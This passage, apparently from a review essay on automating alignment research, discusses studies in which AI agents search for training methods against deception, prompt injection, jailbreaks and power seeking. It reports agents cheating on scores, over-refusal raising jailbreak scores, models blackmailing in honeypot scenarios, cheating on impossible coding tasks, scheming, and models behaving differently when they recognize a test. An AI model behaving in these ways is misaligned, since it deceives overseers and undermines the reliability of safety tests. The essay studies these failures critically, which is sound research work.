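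Wen and colleagues think the cause was the student's small margins. The pretrained version of Sonnet 4 preferred some answers in the production data over others, but too weakly to correct many labels. This fits the formula above, in which a student with small margins leaves the teacher's labels almost unchanged. Much the same weakness made the agents' second method fail on code.

They suspect that the margins understated the model's knowledge. They had prompted it to answer A or B in a single token. Letting it reason first, or comparing the probabilities it assigns to the full answers, might have given stronger margins, but they tried neither.

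An earlier paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), makes this explanation plausible. It introduced a method that gets labels from a pretrained model without a teacher. The method searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and where the model can predict each label from the rest. On three public tests with Llama models, prompting alone was often no better than guessing. The method matched training on correct labels on two of the tests and beat training on crowdworkers' labels on the third. So the pretrained models held information that simple prompting didn't bring out.

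The same team then used a version of this method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. Human researchers devised that method, which differs from EM Posterior, but its success shows that a label-free method can work on a model of this size.

Better prompting wouldn't help if the production labels reflected preferences the model had no way to infer. The 2025 paper includes an extreme case in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. Measuring the margins again with richer prompts would help separate the two explanations without a training run.

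One failed attempt with one method and one way of asking is weak evidence about the agents' methods in general. The size of the gain is also hard to interpret because it is reported in points, not PGR. A gain of 0.5 points would be a PGR of 0.025 if the gap between the production labels and perfect ones were 20 points. With a gap of two points, it would be a PGR of 0.25, about as good as the human baseline on the small models.

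The small models may also have led the agents to discard good methods. Wen and colleagues report that ideas based on reinforcement learning or on learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed, because a model with 4 billion weights isn't capable enough for them. Some of these might work on a model like Sonnet 4, but they would be missed if only the winners of the small search were tested at production scale. Lion's funnel has the same limit. To find such methods, agents would have to run at least part of the search on a more capable student, which takes more compute per experiment.

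## Automated researchers on ten measurable alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) gave agents ten tasks with several scores each, whereas the weak-to-strong agents had one task and one score. (This is Chen Yueh-Han, not the Chen of the Lion project.) For each task, the agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that make small models less prone to a particular failure, such as lying under pressure. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in conversations with an AI auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

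All ten failures have public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues consider research on such failures safer to automate than the tasks Bowkis and colleagues warn about, where people cannot reliably notice an agent's mistakes.

### The search

For each failure, four agents first wrote a shared survey of earlier research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating this cycle:

1. Read the survey and the leaderboard of methods tried so far, and choose a new method.
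2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitoring agent, which rejects methods that use benchmark data or text written by a stronger model.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and share the result with the other agents.

Without the rule against stronger models, an agent could have written good answers itself and trained the small model to copy them. Another monitor read the agents' records afterwards and flagged 2.4% of the attempts as cheating. None of these became a reported method.

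The best method against deception is a good example of what the agents produced. It addresses a model that answers correctly when asked plainly for the capital of Australia, but names Sydney if the user offers a tip for a more welcome answer or plants the false claim in a text. The method first collects the model's own plain answers and then trains it on four main kinds of example:

- With a question that includes pressure, the model should give its plain answer.
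- With a text that contains a false claim, it should correct the claim and then give its plain answer.
- With the same text and a true claim, it should continue normally.
- With a harmless instruction about format, it should obey.

The texts with true claims are otherwise identical to those with false claims, so the model can't succeed by contradicting everything the user adds. The whole training set has 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

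### One score from several benchmarks

Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to optimize. On each one, the evaluator computes the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closed:

$$c = \frac{\text{trained} - \text{untrained}}{1 - \text{untrained}}.$$

This share has the same form as PGR, with the untrained model in place of the teacher and a perfect score in place of the ceiling. A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.9 has closed 0.8 of the gap. The total score is the geometric mean of the $n$ shares, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}$, or zero if any share is zero or negative. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 give a total of 0, whereas their arithmetic mean is 0.53. If the last share rises to 0.1, the total rises to 0.40.

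An agent therefore can't get a good overall score by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others. But the score is noisy when a method closes almost none of the gap on one benchmark. The best method against sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score was 26%, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the third. If it had closed 15% there, its overall score would have been 32%. On a benchmark with 200 questions, half of which the untrained model gets right, going from 8% to 15% takes only seven more correct answers.

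These are the results for all ten failures, with the small model used in the search and the larger one that the researchers tried afterwards:

| Failure | Gap closed | Small model, billions of weights | Larger model, billions of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the goal) | 96% | Qwen, 2 | Qwen, 4 |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma, 2 | Gemma, 9 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Qwen, 2 | Qwen, 4 |
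| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | Phi, 3.8 | Olmo, 7 |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo, 7 | Phi, 14 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi, 3.8 | Phi, 14 |
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama, 3 | Phi, 14 |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama, 3 | Llama, 8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo, 7 | Phi, 14 |
| Sycophancy (caving to the user's beliefs) | 26% | Qwen, 2 | Qwen, 4 |

### What the capability check let through

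A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the evaluator also ran three tests of general ability: 300 questions on academic subjects (MMLU), 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 prompts with exact instructions, such as a required format (IFEval). It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the untrained model's.

With so few questions, a method fails the check only if it loses roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method against reward hacking also lost 10 points in mathematics. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

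The rule is also more lenient than an ordinary significance test. Two intervals stop overlapping only when the difference is about 1.4 times as large as the usual test requires, so the usual test would flag a loss of about 8 or 9 points. By that standard, five of the ten methods probably made their models worse at following instructions.

### The hidden benchmark

Each failure had one more benchmark to test the results. The agents knew it existed but not what it was. It had to use new data but involve the same mechanism as the other benchmarks, so a method against lying under pressure, for instance, would not be tested on whether the model lies when told to.

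The hidden benchmarks varied in how much they differed from the ones the agents optimized on. For prompt injection, the agents optimized on text tasks, while the hidden benchmark has a model use tools and hides the instructions in the tools' output. For power seeking, both benchmarks used text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI collection, but the hidden one used different games. The hidden privacy benchmark was the part of an existing benchmark that covers European data protection law, and the agents had optimized on other parts of it. The power seeking and privacy benchmarks are therefore weaker tests of generalization.

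In all ten cases, the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This is a proper held-out test, because the leaderboard ranked methods only by the benchmarks the agents could optimize. For the later tests, the researchers picked whichever leading method had the best hidden score. This made the hidden benchmark a validation set, so the independent test came from the audits described below.

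However, an untrained model is a weak baseline. Comparing the methods with another training method, tuned with the same effort, would have tested transfer better.

### Audits by another model

Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI model tests another. Here, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented scenarios meant to provoke the failure, talked to the small model for one, three or five turns, and rated its worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The scenarios were new, so a method couldn't score well just by fitting the benchmarks' format. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

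For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from further down the leaderboard, with 100 three-turn conversations each. Lower is better:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Reported method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that such small models may not be able to get much safer, or that returns may be steady but look flat on this scale. They haven't run the experiments needed to distinguish these explanations. The pattern also fits the arithmetic in the first section, where the proxy poorly predicts the order of the finalists.

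The benchmark results for the two failures are similar, with 82% and 79% of the gap closed. In the audits, the reported method closed 86% of the gap to a perfect rating for prompt injection but only 28% for deception. The judge's ratings may not be evenly spaced, so the percentages are not exactly comparable, but the model still scores 5.7 for dishonesty, so that failure is far from fixed.

In another experiment, benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well methods did in the audits. Agents could train a method only if a judge model rated it surprising enough. On sycophancy, this requirement raised the best benchmark score from 23% to 34%, but in the audits the new method was worse than the old one and barely better than no training. On power seeking, the best benchmark score stayed at 41%, but the new method was much safer in the audits. There was only one such run for each failure, so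 the experiment doesn't show whether novelty helps in general.

### Larger models

The researchers reran each method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement on the hidden benchmark persisted for all ten failures, and the trained models scored at least as well as the untrained ones in the audits.

In four of the ten cases, the larger model also came from a different developer. For example, a method found on Llama was tested on Phi. This makes the result more convincing, since a method that depended on the quirks of one model would probably have failed. The methods may transfer well partly because about three-quarters of the methods the agents proposed train a model on its own outputs. The deception method, for example, collects new plain answers from whichever model it trains, so a larger model learns from examples that match what it knows.

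The increase in model size is similar to that from nanochat's 12-layer model to its 24-layer model, and the largest model here has 14 billion weights. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models the size of Claude Opus 4.8.

### Optimizing a single benchmark

Did the methods generalize because the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once? To find out, Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection using only a benchmark called Open-Prompt-Injection. They then tested its best method on the rest:

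| Benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection (optimized) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

The method did not help on Tensor Trust, a set of attacks from an online game in which players try to extract a secret or take control of the model's reply. It worked almost as well on InjecAgent, the test with tools, as on the benchmark the team had optimized for. Chen and colleagues conclude that the solution was specific to one benchmark, but it may instead be specific to one kind of attack, since InjecAgent and the optimized benchmark both hide instructions in material the model is supposed to process.

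InjecAgent is also the hidden benchmark for prompt injection in the main study, so a method that fails on two of the four benchmarks would have easily passed the hidden test. Success on a single hidden benchmark is weaker evidence of a general solution than it seems, which makes the audits more important.

In the larger second part of the experiment, three teams of eight agents worked on jailbreaks in the Phi model, each team optimizing for a different benchmark (HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT). Together they proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453. Of those, 405 passed both the capability check and a check that the model didn't refuse too many harmless requests. On its team's benchmark, the median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap for the HarmBench team, 24.2% for the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% for the StrongREJECT team.

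Almost none of this carried over. The researchers tested each team's winner on three benchmarks that the team hadn't used. For every team, the score rose on one benchmark and fell on the other two, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

The teams could also raise their scores by making the model refuse more. On HarmBench, methods that failed the check on harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, though the check required at least 58%. Without this check, the search would have favoured models that refuse nearly everything. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, also reports that the scores agents optimize often fail to capture the intent of an alignment task.

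The ablation is consistent with Goldie and colleagues' finding that agents tuned on more varied tasks produce better algorithms for hidden datasets. It only compares a single benchmark with sets of three to five, so it doesn't show how many are enough. The benchmarks also need to differ from one another. The three used for deception were all parts of a single benchmark, MASK, which might explain why the improvement in the audits was so much smaller for deception than for prompt injection.

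### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. These people had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and followed the same rules as the agents. The research team then implemented each idea and used it to train the small model with three random seeds.

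The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents worked in parallel, so this took about 32 hours of agent time. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model usage, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

The people, however, never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. This is a serious handicap when the total is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. An agent that scored zero could see which benchmark hadn't improved and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents needed feedback too, since on six of the seven failures they took 2.8 to 14.5 hours to overtake the best human idea. A fairer comparison would let people revise their ideas, or would use only the agents' first attempts.

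In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of six ideas that people submitted without testing. The best human idea closed 68% of the gap but failed the capability check, and the best one that passed closed 51%. The agents reached 82% in the main run. The best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give its own honest answers under pressure.

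The agents' figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Suppose the untrained model answers half the questions correctly on three benchmarks of 200 questions each, and 150 methods would all close exactly 80% of the gap on unlimited data. The luckiest method would then appear to close about 86%. Luck of this size can't explain the agents' lead on deception, let alone on jailbreaks, where they closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. But the comparison uses the benchmarks the agents had optimized their methods for, so it doesn't show how much of their lead would remain on the hidden benchmark or in the audits.

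Human ideas didn't help as starting points either. Thirty runs that each began with a human idea did about as well as 30 that began without one. The researchers also gave five agents five different ideas for jailbreaks. The agents initially explored more kinds of method, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. In the weak-to-strong experiment, by contrast, different starting directions had helped a lot.

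### Searching on large models directly

In two further experiments, the researchers ran the search directly on open models with 32 and 72 billion weights, which avoided the step from small models to large ones. For each model, twelve agents with eight H100 GPUs each worked for a week on ten kinds of harm at once. Running three to five benchmarks for every kind would have taken too long, so the agents directly optimized the Petri ratings, averaged over 548 conversations.

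The mean rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one, and every kind of harm became less severe. Refusals again limited progress. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6% on a version of the geometric mean adapted to ten categories. Another method scored 48.0% and did better in nine of the ten categories, but it was rejected for refusing too many harmless requests.

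### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The last experiment used a production-scale model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix ten alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. This version had received some training on alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. To save time, the agent could create training data but not new training methods. It again optimized Petri ratings, with checks to catch models that refused harmless requests or recognized when they were being tested.

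In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 datasets. The best one had about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public data. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

But the researchers optimized against the same kind of audit that measured their results. Unlike the experiments on small models, this one had no independent test, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 results. Petri is harder to overfit than a fixed set of questions because the auditor responds to the model's answers, but a dataset can still be overfitted to a particular auditor and judge. The jailbreak teams also made large gains on the benchmarks they optimized, and these gains vanished elsewhere.

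Anthropic calls the agent's dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The two amounts of data are not comparable, because the production procedure addresses many more problems than the ten in the audit, and the early version had already been through part of that procedure.

The experiment also doesn't test transfer from small models, since the agent worked on the large one from the start. It shows that an agent can improve a production-scale model on a measure the agent can optimize, whereas the weak-to-strong method Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4 had made no measurable difference. The researchers could test whether the improvement is as general as the released model's by comparing the two models on benchmarks that weren't used in the search. They would also need to repeat the comparison after further reinforcement learning on other tasks, because they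 haven't tested whether the gains survive it.

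## Alignment work whose target cannot be measured

NVIDIA's researchers tested whether Muon works on a model with 72 billion weights by training one and measuring its loss. A failure would have wasted computing time. Some alignment targets don't allow such a test. For example, a company may want to know whether a model more capable than its staff would sabotage their work if it had the chance. Giving the model that chance could be catastrophic, and if the model hides its sabotage well, the company may learn nothing even after release.

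*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A team that wants an AI to make money can score it on a virtual trading account, then on a real one, then on the value of a whole company. Each step is closer to the goal and riskier, but the team can survive some losses and learn from them. In alignment, the most direct test could be the disaster that the work is meant to prevent. Safer tests, such as asking people whether a piece of alignment research looks good, may not measure whether the research works.

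### What can check a proxy

Alignment proxies differ in what can show that they are wrong:

| What can check it | Example of a proxy | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model | Honesty scores of a model with 2 billion weights | Train a model with 9 billion weights the same way |
| An independent audit | How often a model resorts to blackmail in a fixed set of stories | Have an auditing agent invent other situations |
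| Later behaviour in use | How often a model cheats on impossible coding tasks | Count cheating in customers' projects after release |
| Only human judgement | Experiments on a small model built to deceive | Ask experts whether a future model would resemble it |

Chen and colleagues ran the check in the top row, and their deception method still worked on the larger model. But testing on a larger model only shows whether a result holds at that size, and researchers still need a trustworthy score for the larger model.

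Checking a test result against later use suits failures that do limited damage, but it comes too late for a failure that does great harm the first time. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. The model's developer can compare that figure with what happens in real projects, where one faked test result is a nuisance.

### Training close to the test

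*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an independent audit changed the conclusion. The researchers used three sets of fictional scenarios, called honeypots, in which a model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the scenarios on average.

The researchers first tried training on similar scenarios. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as telling the model to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, and deleted the instructions before training. The new answers more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, and training on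 them worked much better.

They also tried a dataset called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma. The assistant only gives advice and has no goal of its own to protect.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour and reasons | about 29 million | 3% |
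| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | 1% |

By this measure, the last two datasets are equally good. Kutasov and colleagues then ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a held-out Petri-style audit that covers many other situations. They report that training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on it. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score.

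Training on near-copies of a test therefore makes the test less informative. A rate of 1% is encouraging for a model that has never trained on such scenarios, but is weak evidence about one that has. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did train on synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

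Distance from the test isn't enough to make training generalize. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote every answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values and character Claude should have. When the researchers skipped this step, the honeypot rate was 19% instead of 1%. They don't describe doing this for the similar scenarios, so the two datasets differ in the quality of their answers as well as in their distance from the test. Rewriting the honeypot transcripts in the same way and repeating the audit would separate the two effects.

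Data even further from the test also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written around blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This was a fairly easy test, because the reinforcement learning also aimed at harmless behaviour. Training that rewards success no matter how it is achieved might undo more of the benefit.

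### Errors that reviewers miss

Someone still has to decide what a good audit score implies about a future model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could go badly wrong at this point, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which today's agents help assess whether the next model is safe, that model helps assess its successor, and so on. Each assessment estimates the probability that the next model isn't *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal).

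Producing this estimate involves what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some are easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't explain how. Others are dangerous because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether" until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. In alignment, people could discover such a mistake by releasing a dangerous model.

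Even if every result is correct, people can combine the results wrongly by treating them as independent. Suppose the chance that a model is scheming starts at 50%, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results mean nothing, the chance of scheming is about 5%, or 50 times as high.

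People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors by agents may be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` where the model under test can read the name. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to read carefully. Eventually their arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

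These reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't report an experiment comparing how well reviewers catch errors in human and AI research. They propose a related experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the researchers caught some entries that gamed the score, but nobody can count any they missed.

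Reviewers who know that AI-produced research contains hidden errors could also give it less weight. That would prevent some false confidence but give up much of the benefit of automation.

### Extending gradable research

Wen and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding from the weak-to-strong experiment that automated research is "already practical" on problems with a gradable outcome, and that the main job left for people is designing good scores. Jan Leike, one of the researchers, gives more examples of such problems in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*. Automated audits can measure the alignment of commercial models, and automated attacks can measure how well safeguards contain an untrustworthy model. Where no score exists, researchers could write a rubric and refine it until it is hard to game.

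Leike also argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Because alignment research is their own field, they should be able to understand the model's work.

The two experiments with automated researchers support the claim about gradable problems if that claim is only about improving scores. Chen and colleagues relied on public benchmarks, which moves the difficult judgement to choosing the benchmarks. Their deception method did much better on the benchmarks than in the audits, and someone still had to decide which result to believe.

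Wen and colleagues also suggest that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would make it possible to work on problems whose outcomes can't be graded. In Anthropic's example, people could use such a method to train Claude to plan research projects, even though they judge plans imperfectly themselves. The trained model could then help evaluate work that is hard to verify.

PGR, the score in that experiment, requires correct labels. Suppose experts judge 100 research plans and make the same kind of mistake on ten of them. A model that judges all 100 correctly would agree with the experts on only 90, while a model that has learned their mistakes would agree on all 100. A search that uses the experts' labels would therefore select the second model. Researchers would have to develop the method on tasks with reliable answers and hope that it also works on tasks without them. It may not,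 since the agents' second method failed on code.

Leike acknowledges that Anthropic's researchers made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending a good part of the year on them. The extension to such tasks is therefore still a research plan. The plan is sensible, but existing results don't show that it will work.

### Practising on questions with known answers

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), takes a position between these two. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a number to improve, such as a model's loss. In ordinary science, people also have to interpret results, but new experiments can prove their interpretations wrong. In *conceptual* research, such as philosophy or long-range strategy, people mostly have to rely on thought and argument. He thinks much of alignment research is ordinary science and expects agents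 to do it well. People have a much weaker record of evaluating conceptual research.

Carlsmith proposes improving that record with automated experiments. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce the results with the AI's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether a debate between two AIs helps readers find them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar tests, using tasks that only experts can check.

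The two sides therefore largely agree on what to try next, but they disagree about how much success on questions with known answers would show about questions without known answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate, as researchers usually design it, breaks a claim down into steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment combines uncertain pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

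Carlsmith also cautions against judging work by its quality alone. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it, but a superintelligence could. The same evidence therefore becomes weaker as the model producing it becomes more capable, and evidence about how the model works and what it is trying to do matters more. A scheming model may answer honestly only where people can check, in which case its honesty on the practice questions would not show that it is honest on the real ones.

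### Rare failures

A model can pass every test because its failures are too rare to show up. If a model behaves well in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In ten million conversations, that would mean 30,000 failures. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million conversations without a failure.

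Honeypots and auditing agents are cheaper because they create the situations in which failure is likely. The overall failure rate is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_i P(\text{situation } i) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{situation } i).$$

A honeypot estimates only the last factor, and only for situations somebody has thought of. Kutasov and colleagues don't compare their honeypot rates with failures in real use. They warn that a 0% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 on these scenarios doesn't guarantee that the model is safe in others.

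Researchers can test whether an audit finds a failure by planting one. Anthropic had a person and an auditing agent examine models that included three overt sabotage agents and two benign models. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. This is direct evidence about the audit, but it is weak because there were so few models. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three about one time in twenty. The saboteurs were also overt, so the result is little evidence that the audit would catch a model that misbehaves once in a million conversations.

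### Failures over days of work

Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for a long time, for instance when many small decisions add up to something nobody approved. Testing for these failures directly is slow, and Carlsmith notes that long tasks also provide few data points.

Short tests are enough if every action carries the same independent risk. With a risk of 0.01% per action, an agent fails in 0.05% of five-action runs and 63% of 10,000-action runs, and a team could predict the second figure from a large number of short runs. But if the risk rises as the work goes on, short runs will miss the rise no matter how many the team does. Learned optimizers have the same problem when their training runs are too short.

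One quicker measurement is a short conversation with an auditor. Chen and colleagues ran audits of at most five turns, very few compared with days of work. Another option is to start the agent in the middle of a task, as the blackmail scenario does by giving the model old emails to read. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes and code from finished research projects and letting them continue, though to measure research ability rather than safety. None of these studies tests whether short runs or prepared histories predict what agents do over several days.

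Some evidence suggests that a simple training setting can mislead. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its safety training used chats without tools. This had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but Kutasov and colleagues think it fell short once models began to act on their own. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the chats made the honeypot scores improve slightly faster, even though the tools were useless for the task. The difference between chatting and acting therefore seems to matter, and researchers can narrow it with little effort.

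Carlsmith suggests studying such gaps for difficult tasks by training a model on easy problems, testing it on medium ones, and using the result to predict its performance on hard ones. A team could do the same with duration, checking whether results from ten minutes predict those from several hours before using them to predict results from several days. This would resemble the funnel in the Lion project, but the last step would remain an extrapolation until someone ran the long test.

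### Models that recognize a test

All these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies half the tests correctly, the measured rate is 10%. If further training raises that share to 90%, the measured rate falls to 2%, although the model's behaviour in use hasn't changed. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

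Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the honeypots as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in science fiction. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

The simplest precaution is to test a model on scenarios that can't have been described in its training data. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. This rules out familiarity with that particular test, but the models could still infer that they are being tested because a situation is strange.

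Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. Leike writes that Anthropic used such methods to estimate how much test awareness affected its results. The company found a dataset that caused a lot of this awareness and removed the dataset from the training of Claude Opus 4.5. The finished model was less aware of being tested and also less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that test awareness had some effect on the results, but a minor one compared with the progress Anthropic's models made in 2025. He doesn't extend this to other companies' models.

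This is encouraging, because if awareness had been hiding a lot of misbehaviour, reducing it should have made the scores worse. But the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so other changes during training could have reduced misbehaviour at the same time, and the model was still somewhat aware. A stronger check would compare test results with behaviour in situations the model has no reason to doubt. A company can get that comparison from ordinary use for cheating on code, but for sabotage by a very capable model it would have to assume that the gap between tests and use is similar.
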